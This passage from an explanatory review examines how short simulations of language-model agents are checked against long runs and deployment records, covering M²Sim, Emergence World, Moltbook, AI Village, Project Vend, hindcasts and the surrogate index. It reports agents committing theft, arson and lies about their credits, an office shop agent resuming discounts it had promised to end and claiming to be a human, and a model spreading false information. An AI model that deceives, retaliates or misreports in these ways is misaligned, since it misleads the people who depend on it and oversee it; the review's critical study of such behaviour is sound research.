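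The timescales could separate again in the opposite direction if the weights settled within days while people took months to change their habits. Experimenters could then hold users' habits constant, run the retraining loop until the model stopped changing, and repeat this for different habits. This assumes that the loop settles, which is not guaranteed when users approve of the wrong behavior.

The gap between fast and slow rates may also change during a deployment, for example if a provider changes its retraining schedule. Karmakar and Dalal show that a fixed burst length and jump length become inadequate when this happens. Their version of projective integration varies both lengths and outperformed existing versions on three test problems. All three were equations whose rates they could calculate, but an experimenter with language-model agents would have to estimate the gap from noisy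 bursts.

### Replacing agents with fitted models

Some researchers avoid restarting detailed agents by fitting a simpler model to them. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) notes that a single run with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. It replaces each agent with a substitute with only a few parameters, fitted from a small number of queries to the language model. A laptop can then simulate a society of any size.

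In one test with a rebuilt version of EconAgent, a simulated economy of language-model agents, the substitutes reproduced its large-scale patterns. A further experiment tested why the agents produced a Phillips curve, in which inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is lower. Varying the prompt wording and the reasoning step separately showed that the reasoning step was responsible.

The method mainly helps experimenters simulate more agents rather than longer periods. A substitute fitted to purchasing agents on their first day would behave like first-day agents for as long as it ran. To include aging, experimenters would have to refit it to agents with larger memories and use memory size as a slow variable.

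### M²Sim

A system called M²Sim combines a learned model of a whole population with language models that play its members. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, built it to simulate how people on Chinese social media react to news events. Each step works as follows:

1. A small neural network predicts how the population is now divided among opinion states, such as positive, neutral and negative. It uses the earlier division, a written summary of the discussion, the participants' personalities and the latest news.
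2. The network also assigns an opinion state to each person taking part.
3. A language model writes each person's reaction, based on that state, the personality, the division of opinion, the news and the summary.
4. Another language model updates the summary.

An earlier system, MF-LLM, passes only a written summary from step to step, and that summary may mention that the crowd is cooling down without recording how many people are neutral. Zhang and colleagues also prove that simulators without opinion states tend to reinforce the majority. If people lean even slightly toward the majority view and the summary is accurate enough, the majority is expected to grow at every step after the last piece of news, so a reversal of opinion depends on luck.

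The researchers used KL divergence to compare the simulated reactions with what people had posted. It is zero when the simulated and real distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

| Test | Language model without population information | MF-LLM | M²Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default length, about 300 steps | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Full events of more than 1,000 steps | 1.830 | 1.249 | 0.309 |
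| Events in which opinion reversed, up to about 40,000 steps | 5.488 | 1.643 | 0.543 |

M²Sim was barely better than MF-LLM in the short test, but over full events its error was a quarter of MF-LLM's. M²Sim's error still grew about sevenfold from the short test to the full events, so explicit population states slowed the loss of accuracy but did not stop it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the training that keeps the population model accurate over many steps. In the 300-step test, its KL divergence was 0.0449, slightly better than the full system's 0.0453. Over full events it was 0.877, nearly three times worse than the full system's. A researcher who compared only the short-test KL divergence would have picked the version that did far worse later. Four of the study's six measures did favor the full system in the short test, but by only 1 to 11 percent.

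M²Sim simulates every step, so it addresses the growth of errors but not the amount of computation that long runs need. Its steps count reactions to an event, not days. The longest events have more interactions than the 36,000 that one purchasing agent handles in 180 days, but the system draws new participants as an event unfolds and keeps no memory for each person. It therefore represents how a population's opinions shift, but not how an individual changes with age.

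The model also needs records of the process it simulates. Zhang and colleagues trained it on real social media events, and each simulation starts with a warm-up on real posts. The purchasing firm could train a similar model of how approvals, notes and habits change, but only after it had recorded several deployments from beginning to end.

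## Checking short runs against weeks-long runs and deployment records

Every method for extending short runs to longer periods must be checked against a long record. A compressed calendar or a projected slope can give an exact date for a change, but only agents that have run that long can confirm it. Researchers can get such records by running a simulation for weeks or by studying deployed agents.

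### Five worlds over 15 days

In the 15-day Emergence World study, Akkil and colleagues compared five worlds with the same ten roles, rules, tools and starting resources, varying only the model behind the agents. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four.

Agents lose energy constantly and die when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn when others vote for their work, though they can also beg for credits or steal them. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception. But the instructions also describe physical dominance as a way to restore "influence," another of the agents' needs, and the conflict mediator's role is to provoke disagreement. Because this setup encourages crime, the crime rates can't be applied to agents working in an office.

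| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson. For the mixed world, the company's blog post gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, repeats the company's figures for other worlds, so it isn't an independent check.

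Agents in the Claude world cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favor. The company interprets this as rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may explain part of it. A proposal passes as soon as six agents besides its author support it, and proposals received just under six votes on average, so some opponents may not have voted before a proposal passed.

### Deception that the crime count missed

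Akkil and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search all 70,489 logged actions for possible deception, then checked what it flagged against records of credits, votes and actions. In the most common lie they confirmed, an agent told its neighbors that it had no credits and was about to shut down when it still had some.

The Claude agents committed no crimes but had the most confirmed deceptions. The table excludes 11 flags raised during two experiments in which these agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others reacted.

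The ranking is less certain than it looks. A lie sent to five neighbors counts five times, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Claude world also lasted longer than some others. It had 18 confirmed deceptions in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, compared with about one a day in the Grok world. The judge belongs to the same model family as the Gemini agents and may have missed some of their lies.

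Only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed world held up when checked against the records. Some of the false alarms came from agents truthfully reporting a theft or a fire.

### How much the first week revealed

Akkil and colleagues say that each world's eventual outcome was essentially fixed within the first week. If so, a one-week run could replace a longer one. As support, they report that their other, unpublished runs had consistent overall outcomes.

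However, the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds had died out by the end of the first week, so there was nothing left to forecast for them. The researchers also assigned the outcome labels after seeing the whole run. A fairer test would be to give someone only the first week's logs from each repeated run and ask them to forecast that run's final state.

The classifier's daily totals also allow a rough test of the claim. They include failed attempts and false alarms, so they are more useful for timing than for the amount of misconduct. The log covers 17 calendar dates, and the table extrapolates linearly from the first seven.

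| World | Flags by day 7 | Straight-line projection for day 17 | Flags by day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |

The three worlds were already in the right order after the first week, but the projections for Gemini and the mixed world were 40 to 50 percent too low. In the Claude world, the classifier flagged nothing until day 10, so a one-week run would have missed the deception. It would probably also have missed most of the deaths in the mixed world, which the company's post dates to around April 8, the eleventh day.

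The company also claims in its post that agent societies reach tipping points instead of declining gradually. The Gemini world is a counterexample, because crime there rose almost in a straight line for the whole run.

Even a perfect forecast of day 15 would not test most slow processes, because the model weights and the roster stayed fixed. The changes came from memories, relationships, rules and deaths. The companies' flagship models might have changed differently.

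### Claude agents in a mixed population

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. They call the change in behavior "normative drift." The table shows the percentage of actions that were violations.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

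The claim that Claude agents picked up bad habits is based on three actions out of 8,168. One agent, Kade, took all three on day 10, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. The threat wouldn't count as a crime under the definition used for the world totals.

Three actions in one quarrel are closer to one event than to three. Suppose a Claude agent has one such quarrel every 8,168 actions, regardless of its neighbors. Kade's counterpart in the Claude world took 1,826 actions, and at that rate it had an 80 percent chance of avoiding a quarrel. The chance that ten equally active agents would all avoid one is 11 percent. The clean record in the Claude world is therefore weak evidence that the mixed population made a difference.

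Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world, so Kade may have been equally willing to retaliate there from the first day and never had a reason to. Experimenters could test this in an afternoon by giving new Claude agents a burned-down home and comparing them with agents that had spent ten days in the mixed world.

The Grok agents are better evidence that the population matters. In the mixed world they committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the rate in the Grok-only world. But the mixed world had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and the Grok-only world lasted about four days.

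Agents running the same model also differed widely. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations, while the third Gemini agent committed three. With two or three agents per model, one agent's role or bad luck can determine the whole model's violation rate.

Crime in the mixed world later leveled off. The paper suggests that the behavior had run its course or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the company's post, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

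### Moltbook's first 78 days

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer record, 78 days of activity on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, from January 27 to April 14, 2026. A program copied new posts every two minutes and collected 2.6 million posts by about 176,000 agents.

The first two weeks were the least typical. On February 9, after the platform received publicity, agents wrote 371,085 posts. Volume then settled at roughly 12,000 to 35,000 posts a day. Average post sentiment, scored by software from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.04 to 0.46 in the first two weeks and stayed between 0.13 and 0.21 from late February. Meta bought the platform on March 10, with no visible effect on volume.

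A short study could easily misjudge a platform like Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), written within three weeks of the launch, said that Moltbook had largely wound down by February 6, but the busiest day in the archive was February 9.

Changes in behavior on the forum seem to have built up little over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that averages stabilized quickly and that individual agents barely responded to feedback or to each other. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) measured how the meanings of 199 words shifted from week to week. The average correlation between one week and the next was 0.167, no different from the result when the weeks were shuffled. On Reddit, a forum for people, it was 0.313, and the order of the weeks did matter.

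These results are evidence that not every large group of agents drifts. They also suggest that a few days from March might represent the forum's ordinary activity fairly well, but a few days from early February would not.

But Moltbook agents interact too rarely to serve as a model for the purchasing firm. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) gives a median of 2.5 interactions a day. At that rate, an agent has 195 interactions in 78 days, about as many as a purchasing agent has in one day.

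Several other problems make changes on Moltbook hard to interpret:

- **Unknown models.** The archive's agent profiles don't record which model or instructions an agent uses. If an owner switches models, the result looks like drift.
- **Human involvement.** Gautam and colleagues describe the authors as exclusively AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public records can't show how much of the early activity people had prompted.
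- **Turnover.** Of the agents in the archive, 28.5 percent posted only once, so a change in the average may reflect different agents.
- **Missing data.** About three quarters of the posts that had received comments have none in the archive.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deploying their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports a one-week deployment, which it describes as too short to observe reputations forming or agents adapting to community norms. The software sometimes condensed an agent's history when its context filled up, and the researchers occasionally had to intervene by hand. Either could produce a sudden change unrelated to the agents' assigned personalities.

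### Nine months in the AI Village

The AI Village follows individual agents for longer. It gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them an open-ended goal every few weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 16 goals and 19 models from April to December 2025. The agents worked two hours each weekday at first and four to five by the end, so the nine months contained about 620 hours of activity, less than twice the 360 hours in Emergence World's 15 days.

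The project's records include examples of memory causing lasting problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing buttons on the screen and recorded the misses as software errors, so it expected the next miss to be an error too. Gemini 3.1 sensibly noted that it should avoid some discussion threads because agents there were talking in circles. When it condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation." AgingBench measures this kind of distortion, and here it occurred in an agent doing open-ended work.

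The Village runs only one copy of each model, so nobody can tell whether such a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same expectation about errors. Running several copies that start with the same saved memory, and several that start with an empty memory, would answer the question.

The agents of late 2025 were much better at staying on task than those of early 2025, largely because newer models had replaced older ones. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how any one agent changes over time. The organizers also increased the working hours, changed the goals, stopped people from joining the chat, and removed OpenAI's o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information.

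AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that when the organizers repeated their 2025 charity fundraiser in 2026, donations fell from about $2,000 to $510, even though the models were more capable. People could no longer talk to the agents, the agents promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The organizers point out that the first fundraiser run by AI agents can happen only once. With one total for each year, nobody can separate the effects of these three changes.

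### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend is a useful counterpart to the simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee questioned the discounts, the agent said it would end them, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March, it also claimed for a day or so to be a person who could deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer.

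Vending-Bench could not have predicted the discounts, because its simulated customers never haggle, and running it for six months instead of one would not have made them haggle. The office customers knew they were dealing with an experimental AI, and some enjoyed testing it, so the shop may have attracted more haggling than an ordinary one.

The shop did better financially in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. By then it had newer Claude models, better tools, stricter procedures and additional agents, including one acting as chief executive. Because of these changes, the improvement can't be credited to the agent's months of experience.

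### Hindcasts

A hindcast starts a model from a past date, hides what happened afterward, and compares the output with the record. Climate scientists start the same model from many past years for more comparisons, and they distinguish errors in the model from errors in the outside conditions it was given. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 older projections of global warming with later temperatures. Ten matched the record, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for wrong assumptions about factors such as greenhouse gas emissions.

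The purchasing firm could run a hindcast as follows:

1. Choose a past date and restore the agents' instructions, model version and memory from that day.
2. Run the short or compressed simulation forward 180 days, without adjusting it to fit what happened.
3. Run it again with the actual outside events, such as price changes and new contract rules, to see how much of the error came from wrong assumptions about them.
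4. Compare both results with the firm's records and with a simple forecast.

The last step matters because a complicated simulation may do no better than a guess. Forecasters measure this with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (squared error of the simulation ÷ squared error of the simple forecast)

Suppose the share of orders that agents passed to a manager fell from 20 to 12 percent, and the simulation predicted 14 percent. A forecast of no change is wrong by eight percentage points and the simulation by two, so the skill is 1 − 4/64, or 0.94. But if a straight line through the first month's data predicted 13 percent, it would be wrong by only one point, and the simulation's skill compared with that line would be 1 − 4/1, or −3.

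A single hindcast can also succeed by luck. Two years of records contain only four non-overlapping 180-day periods, so the firm would need to combine its records with those of other firms.

### The surrogate index

Even a successful hindcast doesn't tell the firm how a new change will turn out. The surrogate index estimates the long-term effect of a change from a short experiment. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang set it out in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). It combines several early measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome, using older data that include both:

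index = expected long-term outcome, given the early measures

predicted long-term effect = average index with the change − average index without it

Besides a fair comparison between the two groups, the method needs two conditions. **Surrogacy** means that the early measures capture the change's whole effect on the outcome, so among cases with the same early measures, knowing which ones received the change does not help predict the outcome. **Comparability** means that the early measures predict the outcome in the new experiment the same way they did in the older data.

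Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. Using employment rates from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller.

The purchasing firm could use the index to choose between two memory systems. Suppose records of past deployments show about 20 bad orders in 180 days, plus 4 for every percent of notes that are wrong on day 10. If 5 percent of notes are wrong on that day with the old system and 3 percent with the new one, the index predicts 40 bad orders with the old system and 32 with the new one.

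Now suppose that tidier notes also make managers trust the agents more, so that after three months they read fewer orders and miss 15 more bad ones. The new system then causes seven more bad orders than the old one. The index wrongly predicts fewer bad orders because this part of the effect doesn't pass through the notes on day 10. Adding the share of orders that managers read to the index would help only if that share had already started to fall by day 10.

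Early measures have been misleading before, including users' approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the short test of M²Sim. No index based on first-week crimes would have predicted the deceptions in the Claude world.

A firm can partly check surrogacy by using early measures to predict an effect it can observe sooner than the final one. If the measures from day 10 don't correctly predict the effect on day 60, the firm shouldn't trust them for day 180. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a new effect could still appear on day 90.

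### Retired models and changing systems

Both methods rely on the past resembling the present. In a hindcast, the laws of physics in 1990 are the same as today's, but the model behind an agent may no longer exist because providers retire old versions. Akkil and colleagues warn that repeating their study exactly depends on which versions remain available.

A newer model used as a substitute may handle the old agents' memories differently, as in the AgingBench tests. It may also have read about the events it is supposed to predict. A model trained in 2026 could "forecast" the prices of 2025 by recalling them from its training data, and its success would be no evidence that it could forecast those of 2027.

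A surrogate index needs complete records of past deployments, but these come from agents with older models. For example, abandoning a task in the first week might have been a good predictor of failure for early 2025 agents and a poor one for later agents. The relationship can also change during the study, when the provider releases an update or the firm rewrites its approval rules.

Companies can reduce these problems by planning ahead. A firm that runs its agents on an open model can keep the weights indefinitely. It can also leave a few agents on the old version when the others switch, then measure the effect of the update by comparing the two groups. Weekly copies of memory, instructions and rules would provide starting points for future hindcasts. None of this helps with deployments that have already ended without such records.

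### A simulator built from one real attempt

Even detailed records of a real task don't guarantee a valid simulation. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat. The model had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to produce as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it produced two. They then built a simulation of the first two shifts from the messages, receipts and photos.

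In the simulator, a language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. It follows a file of facts that the real workers observed, such as the five folding stands in one shop. For details they didn't observe, software draws plausible values, which differ between versions of the task. Setbacks are meant to occur as often as they did in Cairo.

GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp in the simulation, and 9.2 when it received a one-page note on where to buy parts and who could wire them. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 without the note and 4.6 with it. Without the note, differences between repeats of the same version accounted for 88 percent of the variance in Opus's results. A single run, such as the one Akkil and colleagues published for each world, can therefore be a poor guide.

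To check the simulator, Ahmed and Khalil had another model audit every trial for departures from the facts file. They also compared the rates of eight kinds of setback with those in Cairo, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped for six. In the comparison, real technicians had missed three of five promised times, but the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20. The audits could not catch this error because they checked trials only against the facts file, which was itself wrong.

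The paper also shows why such checks become harder over longer periods. At each step, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by some amount, and:

error in the expected score ≤ highest possible score × sum of the expected errors at each step

If the error were 0.001 at every step, the expected score after 240 steps could be wrong by at most 24 percent of the maximum. After 1,000 steps, or five days of a purchasing agent's interactions, the limit reaches 100 percent, which allows any possible error. The actual error may be far below this limit, since some mistakes cancel out or don't matter, but the formula can't show that.

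Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that Memphis scores predict performance with real workers. They can compare the scores with only one real attempt, and they already knew how it had failed when they developed the simulator. After the same two shifts in Cairo, GPT-6.1 Sol had no finished lamps, which is consistent with an average of 1.0 but also with many other averages. The simulator makes one strong prediction that would be easy to test, which is that a manager in Cairo with the one-page note should be able to deliver about nine lamps in two shifts.
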